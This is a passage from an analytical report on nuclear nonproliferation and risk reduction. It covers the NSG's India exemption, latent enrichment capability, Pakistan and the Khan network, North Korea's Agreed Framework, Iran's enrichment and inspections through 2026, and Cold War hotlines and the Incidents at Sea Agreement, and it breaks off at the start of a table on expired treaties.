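The NSG decides by consensus, so any member can block a change. In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India from the requirement for full safeguards. India agreed to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspection and continue its moratorium on testing. It kept its weapons and stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Supporters argued that the exemption brought more Indian reactors under safeguards. Critics replied that India, whose test had led to the group's creation, now had the treaty's main commercial benefit without joining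 it. Pakistan wanted the same exemption and did not get it. China, which joined the group in 2004, has continued to build power reactors in Pakistan, arguing that its earlier agreements allow this. China has also used the consensus rule to keep India from becoming a member.

### Why a civilian plant has done most of the work

Latent capability is the ability to build a nuclear weapon fairly quickly without having built one. An enrichment plant provides much of it, because the same kind of machine can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, and most of the work comes at the start. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. Enrichment removes the others:

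| Share of uranium-235 | Example | Atoms left | Atoms removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | Natural uranium | 1,000 | 0 |
| 3.67% | Fuel for a power station | 191 | 809 |
| 20% | Fuel for some research reactors | 35 | 965 |
| 60% | Iran's most highly enriched stock | 12 | 988 |
| 90% | Nuclear weapons | 8 | 992 |

A plant making ordinary reactor fuel has already removed about four-fifths of the atoms it would have to remove to make weapons material. At 60 percent enrichment, it has removed nearly all of them. This count is simplified, because real plants also lose some uranium-235, but it explains why a stock of civilian fuel can worry other governments.

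In *Almost nuclear*, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) listed every enrichment and reprocessing plant they could identify from 1939 to 2012. They found 241 plants in 31 countries, and only ten of those countries went on to build nuclear weapons. No more than 22 countries had a plant running in any one year.

Even this count is generous, because 40 percent of the plants were laboratory facilities, some of which could produce very little. The political scientist Scott Sagan criticises a looser claim, made by Greenpeace in 2005, that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons within several months.

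Countries sometimes develop latent capability for military reasons rather than as a by-product of nuclear power. Fuhrmann and Tkach found that 22 of the 31 countries had built at least one plant for military purposes, and 21 had built one in secret. So at least 12 countries started a plant with a military purpose but never acquired a weapon. More countries may soon have plants of their own. Russia has over 40 percent of the world's enrichment capacity, and RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, reports that the American ban on Russian enriched uranium from 2028 has led other countries to consider enriching their own.

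### How much does foreign help matter?

If supply controls work, countries that get help from abroad should be more likely to build the bomb. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, tested this with data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. He looked at "sensitive" assistance, which he defined as helping a country design or build a weapon, supplying it with a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helping it build an enrichment or reprocessing plant.

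Countries that had received such help were about eight times as likely to acquire nuclear weapons in a given year as similar countries that had not. Among the 18 countries with active weapons programmes, recipients were a little over four times as likely to do so as non-recipients. The second comparison is more useful because it leaves out countries that wanted neither the help nor the bomb, but it is very uncertain. Kroenig's standard errors imply that the true figure could be from 1.1 to 17 times.

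The number of cases is small. Of the nine countries that acquired nuclear weapons in the period, only China, Israel and Pakistan had received sensitive assistance. Kroenig's results did not change when he removed any one of the three. But his list of 12 recipients also includes Japan, Brazil, Egypt and Algeria, and only four of the 12 have nuclear weapons today. A country's own industry seems to have mattered more than foreign help. Countries above a certain level of steel and electricity production were about 30 times as likely to acquire the bomb as those below it.

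Kroenig does not count research reactors as sensitive, so his list also leaves out the case that led to the NSG, in which a Canadian reactor supplied India's plutonium.

Governments that provide sensitive nuclear help often want the recipient to have the bomb. *Exporting the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) finds that suppliers act for strategic reasons rather than for money. They are more likely to help a country with which they share an enemy, as China did with Pakistan against India. An export list can do little to stop a supplier that is trying to spread the technology.

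### Kemp's case against relying on technology controls

Kroenig's findings suggest that denying help is worthwhile, but Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, doubts that governments can keep the technology out of reach for long. He reviewed the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries, along with once-secret American and British government studies. He concludes that nearly every state could now build a basic centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign help or goods that exporters can control. Small centrifuge plants are also very hard to detect.

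Thirteen of the 20 countries built their plants without outside help, according to *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* by Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), 14 countries managed with minimal resources. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier had disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. He thinks the remaining difficulty is running a research and development programme, which defeated Libya and possibly Iraq. Most countries that mastered the centrifuge, such as Italy and Sweden, never built a weapon. Kemp therefore wants governments to pay more attention to why countries seek the bomb, including the threats they face and the status they hope to gain.

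Both researchers could be right, since foreign help can make a country likelier to get a bomb, and to get it sooner, even if most countries could eventually manage without it. Fuhrmann and Tkach's data fit this view. Of the 31 countries in their data, 27 had foreign help with at least one plant, but only 70 of the 241 plants had any. According to Jenkins, Kemp also accepts that controls slow countries down and make it harder for them to build high-performance machines.

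Kroenig and Kemp differ more over why some countries failed to build the bomb. Iraq tried several methods of enriching uranium between 1981 and 1991, with little success. Kroenig attributes this to the difficulty of the work without outside help, while Kemp suspects that the Iraqi state managed the program badly. Kroenig's other main example is Egypt, which he argues never got the bomb because no supplier would give it substantial help. His own table, however, lists French help with reprocessing in 1980, which weakens the example.

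### Pakistan and the war in Afghanistan

Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, Pakistan's new leader, decided to seek nuclear weapons in early 1972, weeks after the country lost a war with India and Bangladesh's independence took away more than half its population. Pakistan arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France, as South Korea tried to do, but France backed out in 1978 under American pressure. Supply controls blocked Pakistan's quickest route to plutonium, but by then the country was working on uranium enrichment.

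The designs came from the Netherlands. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked there since 1972 for a company that did research for Urenco, the British, Dutch and West German enrichment firm. His job gave him access to secret centrifuge designs. After India's test he wrote to Bhutto offering to help, and in December 1975 he left for Pakistan with copies of designs.

Dutch officials had already become suspicious of Khan and moved him to less sensitive work. Ruud Lubbers, economics minister at the time and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan because it wanted to watch him. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not been properly summoned. Export lists could not have prevented this theft, but better security at one company or an arrest in 1975 might have.

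The United States cut off most aid to Pakistan in April 1979, as its new nonproliferation laws required. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the main route for American support to the Afghan resistance. In 1981 Congress waived the sanctions and the Reagan administration offered Pakistan $3.2 billion over six years. In 1984 Reagan asked the country's military ruler, Zia-ul-Haq, not to enrich uranium above 5 percent. Pakistan exceeded that limit, and the aid continued.

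A 1985 law made further aid depend on the president certifying each year that Pakistan did not have a nuclear explosive device. Reagan and then George H. W. Bush did so until 1989. Bush refused in October 1990, more than a year after the last Soviet troops left Afghanistan. Kroenig dates Pakistan's first assembled weapon to 1990, though other accounts put its ability to build one a few years earlier.

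China had meanwhile given Pakistan much of what Western governments were trying to deny it. Between 1981 and 1986, by Kroenig's account, China supplied highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design. Chinese technicians stayed until the enrichment plant was fully working. China belonged to neither the Nuclear Suppliers Group nor the Non-Proliferation Treaty at the time.

The threat of losing American support deterred other allies from seeking the bomb, but it was weak in Pakistan's case because the United States needed Pakistan's help in the Soviet-Afghan war. After 1981, Pakistan did not have to choose between its nuclear programme and American aid. Firmer sanctions might still have failed, because Pakistani leaders saw an Indian bomb as a threat to their country's survival, and the American aid cut-off of 1979 had not changed their minds.

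### The Khan network

Khan had built a network of foreign suppliers to equip Pakistan's programme, and from the late 1980s he used it to sell to other countries. Iran was the first customer, followed by Libya and North Korea, which both began receiving enrichment technology in 1997, according to Kroenig. Libya also got a weapon design. The network relied on European businessmen, trading companies in Dubai and a factory in Malaysia, and exploited weak export laws.

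It is still unclear how much the Pakistani government knew about the transfers. At a Carnegie Endowment (2010) event, the analyst David Albright argued that those to North Korea seemed to have some official backing, while those to Libya and most of those to Iran did not. Fuhrmann and Tkach, by contrast, count the transfers to Iran as state assistance. This matters for policy because diplomatic pressure on Pakistan could have stopped a government programme but not a private trade it did not know about. Albright also thought that such networks are rare because they are hard to organise.

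American and British intelligence services watched Khan's network for several years before they acted. Waiting let them learn who was involved, but it also gave Khan more time to sell. In October 2003 they had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted to Italy, where officials seized the cargo. Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, was already in secret talks with both governments, and in December he announced that he would give up his nuclear weapons programme.

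Libya's disclosures exposed much of the rest of the network. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him directly. In April the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires every state to control sensitive exports and outlaw private trafficking in them. Until then, a country outside the NSG had no general legal duty to do either.

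Libya is good evidence for Kemp's view that buying technology is not enough to build nuclear weapons. It had pursued them on and off since the early 1970s and had plenty of oil money, but even with the Khan network's help, it gave up before it had a working enrichment plant.

### North Korea and the plutonium freeze

Export controls had less effect on North Korea's first weapons because the country did not need to import a reactor to make the plutonium. It built one at Yongbyon largely by itself and started it in 1986. A bargain with the United States, rather than export controls, slowed the programme.

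North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not accept safeguards until 1992. Inspectors soon found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. American intelligence thought North Korea might have enough for one or two weapons. In March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In the spring of 1994 it unloaded the reactor's used fuel, which contained enough plutonium for about five more weapons.

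The Clinton administration drew up plans to bomb Yongbyon but thought an attack could start a war that would devastate South Korea. Former president Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang in June and reopened negotiations, and the two governments signed the Agreed Framework in October.

North Korea agreed to shut down the reactor and the reprocessing plant, stop building two larger reactors, and let IAEA inspectors monitor the freeze. In return, a consortium led by the United States would build two modern power reactors, which are harder to use for weapons, with a target date of 2003. The United States would also arrange deliveries of 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first new reactor was ready, and both governments would move towards normal relations.

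The freeze on plutonium held for eight years. The small reactor could otherwise have produced enough plutonium for roughly one weapon a year, and the fuel unloaded in 1994 stayed in containers under IAEA monitoring. Halting construction of the two unfinished reactors mattered most. American officials estimated that together they could have made enough plutonium for dozens of weapons a year. By the end of the freeze, neglect had left them beyond repair, and North Korea never completed them. It might have struggled to finish them anyway, so the number of weapons the Framework prevented is uncertain but could be large.

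North Korea secretly worked on enrichment despite the Framework, with help from Khan. The United States and its partners also fell behind the original timetable. They often delivered the oil late and did not pour the concrete for the first power reactor until August 2002. Congress disliked paying for the deal, and the Bush administration distrusted it from the time it took office in 2001.

In October 2002 American diplomats confronted North Korea about enrichment. They said North Korean officials had admitted to it, which North Korea later denied. The consortium stopped the oil shipments the following month. In December North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the treaty. It claimed it needed to give only one more day's notice because it had used up the rest of the required three months in 1993. It then separated the stored plutonium and conducted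 its first nuclear test in October 2006. Kristensen and Korda now put its arsenal at about 60 warheads.

The United States passed over several alternatives. Bombing Yongbyon in 1994 might have destroyed the reactor, but the risk to South Korea made this a poor option. In late 2000 the Clinton administration came close to a missile agreement with North Korea, but the next administration did not pursue it. In September 2005 North Korea pledged to abandon its nuclear weapons in a joint statement with five other countries. That same month the US Treasury acted against a Macau bank that held North Korean money, and talks stalled until after North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006.

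The most promising alternative was probably to keep the plutonium freeze in 2002 and negotiate separately about enrichment, because the stored plutonium could supply weapons within months, while the uranium programme seems to have been years from doing so. North Korea did not show foreign visitors a centrifuge plant until 2010. Defenders of the Bush administration reply that rewarding a government caught cheating would have encouraged it to cheat again. Their concern is reasonable, but the fuel oil was a small concession for keeping inspectors at Yongbyon.

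### Iran before and after the 2015 deal

It is still uncertain whether Iran's latent capability will lead to a weapon. Iran obtained its first centrifuge designs from Khan's network in the late 1980s and was secretly building a large enrichment plant at Natanz when an opposition group revealed it in 2002. In a 2007 estimate that Kroenig cites, American intelligence agencies said Iran might be able to produce nuclear weapons as early as 2009. Seventeen years after that date, it is not known to have done so. This supports Kemp's emphasis on political choice, although sanctions, sabotage and diplomacy also slowed the programme.

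The most important diplomatic limit was the deal that Iran reached in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges, according to Jenkins. The deal let it keep about 6,100 for ten years and use about 5,000 of them to enrich uranium. For 15 years, Iran would not enrich uranium above 3.67 percent or keep more than 300 kg of enriched uranium. It also agreed to redesign a reactor that could have produced plutonium and to accept closer inspections than the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires.

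American officials measured the deal's effect by "breakout time", the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. They estimated that the deal lengthened it from two or three months to about a year. Making a usable weapon would take longer, because Iran would also have to turn the uranium into a warhead and fit it to a missile. The extra months were meant to give other governments time to detect a violation and respond.

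Jenkins, writing during the negotiations with Iran, asked whether deep cuts in centrifuges were essential if technology controls could never be more than a hurdle. He suggested that good inspections and a convincing lack of motive might be enough. The cuts clearly helped, because inspectors are more useful when a violation takes a year than when it takes two months. But this period, called breakout time, describes only the plants that inspectors know about. Access to centrifuge factories probably did more to guard against a secret plant than the limit on how many centrifuges Iran could run.

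President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018, arguing that its limits expired too soon and did not cover Iran's missiles. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them in stages. In 2021 it stopped allowing the extra inspections and began enriching uranium to 60 percent. In February 2023 a senior Pentagon official put the breakout time at about 12 days.

Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent before the first strikes in June 2025, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That stock contained about 264 kg of uranium-235, which would be enough for about ten weapons after further enrichment, at the standard allowance of 25 kg per weapon.

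### What inspectors can see in Iran now

Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, the day the IAEA's board found the country in breach of its safeguards agreement. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but the visit never took place because Israel began bombing Iran that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

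The United States joined the attack on 22 June, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month. Iran and the agency agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo that September, but Iran cancelled them on 20 November. These dates come from the IAEA's November 2026 report, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the board that by the time Iran cancelled the procedures, inspectors had returned to many of the sites that the attacks had not damaged (IAEA 2025). A new war began on 28 February 2026, with further strikes on nuclear facilities.

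In the quarter before the IAEA board's November 2026 meeting, inspectors visited only Iran's undamaged power station at Bushehr. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026) reports that they have had no access to the bombed sites since June 2025. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to have been working, but Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. The IAEA has also lost "continuity of knowledge", its unbroken record of where the material is. It therefore cannot confirm that Iran has not diverted any uranium to weapons, though this is not evidence that Iran has done so.

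A preliminary agreement between the United States and Iran in June 2026 would have required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium (AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions*, 2026). Iran refuses to send the uranium abroad (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). By early December the two governments were not negotiating, according to an Axios report in Lebanon24's *رغم جهود الوسطاء... لا محادثات جدية مع إيران*. Iran wants the United States to lift sanctions and end a naval blockade first.

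Some governments may have hoped that latent capability would protect them without their having to build a bomb. Fuhrmann and Tkach found that, from 1945 to 2000, countries with latent capability were nearly 40 percent less likely to become the target of a military dispute in a given year, though they called the evidence preliminary. They also noted that latent capability can provoke preventive attacks, as when Israel bombed nuclear sites in Iraq and Syria. Iran's experience fits that warning much better than it fits the average result.

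### How many years did the controls buy?

The next table gives rough estimates of the delay in each country. They are judgments about what would have happened otherwise, and the figure for Pakistan is especially uncertain.

| Country | What slowed the programme | Time bought | What ended the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Loss of the French plant, export controls | Perhaps a few years | Khan's designs, Chinese help and weak American pressure during the Afghan war |
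| Libya | Export controls, sanctions and poor management | Up to 30 years | The delay lasted until Libya gave up in 2003 |
| North Korea | Agreed Framework | About 8 years for plutonium | The dispute over enrichment and the end of oil shipments and inspections in 2002 |
| Iran, 2015 deal | Limits on enrichment and closer inspections | About 3.5 years with a breakout time near one year | American withdrawal in 2018, then Iranian breaches from 2019 |
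| Iran, strikes since 2025 | Destruction of known enrichment plants | Unknown | Unclear whether it has ended |

The French plant could have started separating plutonium in Pakistan in the early 1980s, and Pakistan was producing highly enriched uranium by the middle of the decade. Controls on the sale of plants and equipment therefore caused little delay there. They may have done more in Libya, where poor management made every missing part harder to replace. The longest well-documented delay in a programme that later produced a weapon came from the Agreed Framework, which compensated North Korea for no longer using a reactor it already had.

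Delay is valuable if a government's motives change before the delay ends. Gaddafi eventually wanted trade and an end to sanctions more than he wanted the bomb. North Korea's leaders did not change their minds, and the eight-year freeze ended without a settlement that gave them a reason to disarm.

The Pentagon estimated in July 2025 that the first strikes on Iran, in June, had set its nuclear programme back by up to two years. The delay could be much shorter if Iran can still reach its 440 kg of uranium and has even a small working plant, but inspectors cannot currently check either condition.

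## What did hotlines and incident agreements achieve at low cost?

Export controls and inspections are meant to keep governments from building nuclear weapons. Hotlines and other risk-reduction measures deal with weapons that already exist, and they are easy to agree on because they don't require anyone to give up a weapon. Their value depends on how often accidents and misunderstandings have brought nuclear-armed states close to war, and on whether a faster message or a clearer rule would have helped.

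### Three near misses

In October 1962 the United States found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent President Kennedy a long letter suggesting a settlement. The letter took almost 12 hours to reach Washington in full. Before the Americans replied, a tougher message arrived demanding that they also remove their missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev broadcast his final acceptance on Moscow radio because that was faster than sending it through diplomats.

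The Cuban missile crisis ended when the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw its missiles, and Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. There is strong evidence that war was close. On 27 October, a Soviet crew shot down an American reconnaissance plane over Cuba. The same day, American ships dropped small explosive charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. A crew member later said that the captain ordered the torpedo made ready and that another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it, though accounts differ. The United States had told Moscow what its signals to submarines meant, but the explanation apparently never reached the crews.

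On 26 September 1983 Soviet satellites reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more missiles, and ground radars showed nothing. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had probably triggered the warnings. Much of the story rests on Petrov's own account, which became public only in the 1990s. His superiors might also have waited for radar confirmation, so it is unclear how much depended on him.

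The alarm of 25 January 1995 came from a rocket that Norwegian and American scientists launched to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators thought it might be a missile from an American submarine, but within minutes officers could see that it was not heading for Russia. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had for the first time used his nuclear briefcase, which connects the president to his commanders. Relations with the United States were good, and some analysts suspect that Yeltsin exaggerated the danger. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but nobody had passed the notice on to the radar crews.

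### The hotline and its successors

Before the Cuban missile crisis, both superpowers had proposed better communication between their leaders, but as part of much larger disarmament plans. *Hot Line Agreements*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that in December 1962 the United States suggested agreeing on a communications link separately from those plans. The two governments signed the hotline agreement six months later. Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward in arms control".

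The hotline carried printed messages between teletype machines over a telegraph cable, with a radio link as backup. It was never a red telephone. Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* (2013) says a telephone link was not technically available, but that can't be the whole reason, since telephone cables already crossed the Atlantic. Writing also suited the purpose better, because it gave translators time to be accurate and leaders time to think before they answered. The two governments added satellite circuits in 1978 and fax machines in 1986, but kept to written messages.

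During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, in the Mediterranean. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Soviet leaders that the American aircraft heading towards the area were going to help the ship. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria. Johnson moved his fleet closer to the Syrian coast.

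Kosygin may have been bluffing. A hotline delivers a message sooner but gives the recipient no way to check whether it is true. In 1979, President Carter used the line to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, even though they had killed the Afghan president at the start of the invasion.

The superpowers used the hotline again during the October 1973 war. But the Soviet Union sent the most alarming message of that crisis through its ambassador, warning that it might send forces to the Middle East alone. The United States responded by raising the alert level of its forces worldwide. Better communication did not stop either government from making threats.

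Three later agreements dealt with more specific dangers. The table compares all four measures with the near misses.

| Measure | What the two governments agreed to do | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Keep a direct written link between their leaders | Yes in 1962, by saving hours |
| Accidents agreement, 1971 | Report nuclear accidents and unidentified objects on warning systems at once, and give notice of some missile launches | Probably not in 1983, because the alarm was over within minutes |
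| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | Staff an office in each capital, day and night, to exchange notifications | Perhaps in 1995, if Norway had been able to use a similar office |
| Launch notifications, 1988 | Give at least 24 hours' notice of every long-range ballistic missile launch, with the launch and impact areas | No in 1995, because it did not cover a Norwegian research rocket |

The centres mostly handle routine messages, including the notifications that New START required. On 11 September 2001, American officials also used theirs to reassure the Kremlin that the heightened US military alert was not directed at Russia, according to *From declaration to feasibility*, a paper from the European think tank ECFR.

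None of these measures would clearly have helped Petrov, who had minutes to judge whether his own country's satellite warning was false. Washington would have denied an attack if called, but the Soviet Union would have expected the same denial during a real one.

### Rules for a game of chicken

The best-documented measure is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. In the mid-1960s the Soviet navy began operating far from home, and its crews harassed American aircraft carriers by aiming weapons at them, shining searchlights and cutting across their path. American pilots flew low over Soviet ships. On 10 and 11 May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with two different Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, suggested that the navy might be allowed to open fire in such cases. The historian David Winkler described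 these events in a talk published in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996).

The United States proposed talks on incidents at sea in April 1968, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970. A Soviet captain told an American delegate that one reason for accepting was his navy's worry about the judgment of the young officers commanding its new missile ships. Naval staff then negotiated the agreement in only two nine-day sessions, according to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*.

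Under the rules, ships must stay far enough apart to avoid a collision, and a ship watching another must not endanger or embarrass it. Crews must not simulate attacks, launch objects towards the other ship or shine lights at its bridge. They use agreed signals to show what they are about to do. Pilots must be careful near the other side's ships and aircraft, and must not perform aerobatics over ships. Each government gives three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger ships or planes. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to merchant ships.

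The Soviet delegation wanted fixed minimum distances. The Americans refused, partly because fixed distances would have made it harder to gather intelligence. At American insistence, the agreement also left out encounters between submarines, some of which were among the most dangerous.

Under the Incidents at Sea (IncSea) agreement, complaints go through naval attachés rather than ordinary diplomats, and delegations from the two navies meet every year to review them. In 1983, the American navy secretary, John Lehman, said that when a form of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting and it stopped. He said the Americans also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained (Winkler 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*).

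The meetings also gave Soviet admirals a direct relationship with the American navy that no other Soviet service had. The admirals had a reason to protect that relationship, even when a particular rule was inconvenient.

### How far did incidents fall?

*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) gives the most quoted figure, a fall in incidents from 100 a year to 40 within two years. Pedrozo took it from a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired admiral, rather than from naval records.

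Winkler's own book gives much lower numbers. According to Bogart's *Book Review* (2018), it lists some 250 hostile encounters between 1945 and 1972 and over 300 reportable incidents from then until 2016, or about nine a year before the agreement and seven a year after it. At 100 incidents a year, the total would have reached 250 in less than three years, so the two sources must be counting different things. Winkler's later total also includes incidents with China, so comparing his two totals understates the fall in incidents between the superpowers.

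Sources agree more that incidents at sea declined than on how much they declined. According to McKinney's review, Winkler's *Incidents at Sea* (2019) demonstrates a dramatic fall in both their number and severity. Lehman, who served in an administration with little wish to praise Soviet conduct, said in 1985 that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s (quoted by FAS). But McKinney also notes that Winkler uses almost no Russian sources. Soviet records might show more incidents that American crews caused.

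### Was it détente?

The agreement was signed at the Moscow summit of May 1972, alongside SALT I, when relations were improving. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders 2012) lists this détente as one of three reasons for the agreement, along with fear that an incident might escalate and the two navies' increasingly similar spying on each other. Crews might have behaved better after 1972 even without the agreement.

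The restraint was first tested in October 1973, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides in the Arab-Israeli war. Pedrozo reports no serious incidents between them, which suggests that détente was not the only reason for the restraint.

The agreement faced a harder test after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In April 1980 the United States accused Soviet crews of eight violations around the *Harlan County*, an American ship observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. The US Navy's leaders considered postponing that year's review of the agreement, which was due to be held in Moscow. M. J. Cifrino, a Pentagon lawyer, argued that postponing would let the Soviet government claim that the agreement had been broken, and that the review was the place to seek redress. The delegation went but declined the usual lavish entertainment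 outside Moscow. Its hosts repeatedly pointed out that the Soviet navy had taken no part in the invasion.

In September 1983, long after détente had ended, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships then interfered with the American and Japanese recovery operation. The United States protested under the Incidents at Sea Agreement and the interference stopped, according to *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016).

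Détente therefore helps to explain why the governments signed, but not why the navies kept to the rules in the early 1980s. Incidents probably also fell because the Vietnam War ended and the inexperienced Soviet captains of 1970 gained experience. Yuan Zhang, a Chinese historian, argues that the agreement changed the form of the confrontation without easing tension. That may be true, but the agreement was meant to prevent collisions, which it could do even while the navies remained hostile.

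The Incidents at Sea Agreement worked less well where the two governments disagreed about the law. In February 1988 two American warships asserted a right of passage by sailing through waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed, and Soviet ships rammed both. The agreement covered only the high seas. The following year the Soviet Union accepted the right of passage, and the United States indicated that it no longer needed to demonstrate that right there.

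### Why similar rules have done less with China

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for 11 days. For hours after the collision, American officials could not get senior Chinese officers to take their calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though a secure line had linked the two ministries since 2008.

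China and the United States also have rules. In 1998 they agreed to hold regular talks on safety at sea. Many provisions of that agreement came from the 1972 one, although the U.S. Naval Institute notes that it left out the earlier agreement's special signals. Redden and Saunders argued in 2012 that inadequate rules were not the main problem. China regards American surveillance near its coast as illegitimate and accepts some danger to discourage it. The Soviet Union wanted to watch American ships as closely as the Americans watched its own, so both gained from making surveillance safer. In 2012, China did much less surveillance of this kind.

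A navy-to-navy agreement would also not cover many of the ships involved. Pedrozo found that Chinese civilian agencies were responsible for most of the harassment between 2005 and 2009. In one 2009 case, two cargo ships stopped in front of the American surveillance ship *Impeccable*, forcing it to make an emergency stop.

The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky or coercive Chinese encounters with American aircraft in the two years to October 2023, more than in the previous decade, The Washington Times (2023) reported. The count comes from one government, which released details of only 15 of the encounters, according to ASPI's *China's air and maritime coercion*. Still, differences in reporting alone can't easily explain such a large increase.

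Russia has also relaxed its restraint when it wanted to send a message. In April 2016, Russian attack aircraft repeatedly flew low over the American destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic. In February 2017, another Russian attack aircraft passed within 200 yards of the *Porter* in the Black Sea at more than 500 knots. The agreement was in force during both incidents, and the two navies held a review in July 2017. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute suggests reconsidering fixed distances for aircraft, since radar and satellite navigation now make such distances easy to measure.

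### Does making a crisis safer encourage recklessness?

Leaders who trust the hotline and the rules might provoke more crises because they expect to be able to stop in time. The Chinese case offers some support for this. Redden and Saunders find that Chinese leaders tend to see the risk of escalation from incidents at sea as limited and manageable, and this makes harassment seem low-risk.

But hotlines that Chinese officers often don't answer can hardly create that confidence. Any extra recklessness would also have to be large to cancel the benefit. If a measure halves the chance that a crisis leads to war, leaders would have to cause more than twice as many equally dangerous crises before the overall risk rose. Nobody has measured either effect. The argument about recklessness is strongest for measures that make deliberate threats safer, since a captain who wants to frighten an opponent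 may exploit the rules. It is weakest for measures that prevent accidents, because no leader gains from having a research rocket mistaken for a missile.

### What still operates, and what China could add

Most of these measures have outlived the treaties that limited weapons. The hotline, the risk reduction centres and the 1988 launch notifications all remain. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep sending those notifications. The Incidents at Sea Agreement is also still in force. The U.S. and Russian navies held their yearly review in Moscow in May 2021, after missing 2020 because of the pandemic, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

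Other countries have copied the 1972 agreement, but *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (Anthony, Su and Saalman, 2023) reports that the number of incidents has also grown and that it is unclear how well the existing arrangements work. More navies now meet more often, so the increase does not show that the agreements have failed.

The clearest gap is between the United States and China, which have no launch-notification agreement with each other, although Russia has one with each of them. China voluntarily notified the United States of missile tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026, but has rejected calls for a new commitment. ECFR proposes an agreement among all three, which would fit the dialogue on nuclear risks that their presidents announced in Shenzhen in November 2026.

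Under such an agreement, notice would no longer depend on China's goodwill at the time of each test, and the United States would also have to warn China. The US warnings could matter more in future, because China is building an early-warning system and may plan to launch its missiles on warning of an attack. New warning systems are prone to errors, as the Soviet satellites were in 1983, and an operator who knows about a test in advance is less likely to mistake it for an attack.

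The agreement would do nothing about false alarms that occur without a launch, and little about a deliberate crisis over Taiwan. It would also require an office in Beijing that is staffed around the clock and passes each notice to early-warning operators. In 1995, Norway notified Russia of a planned rocket launch, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar operators.

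## Why did so many nuclear agreements end?

The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement have lasted through every dispute since the 1970s, but no treaty now caps American or Russian nuclear weapons. The table shows how four such treaties ended. It also covers Open Skies, which let members photograph each other's territory from unarmed aircraft.

| Agreement | In force | Lifetime | How it ended | Stated reason |
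|---|---|---|---|---|
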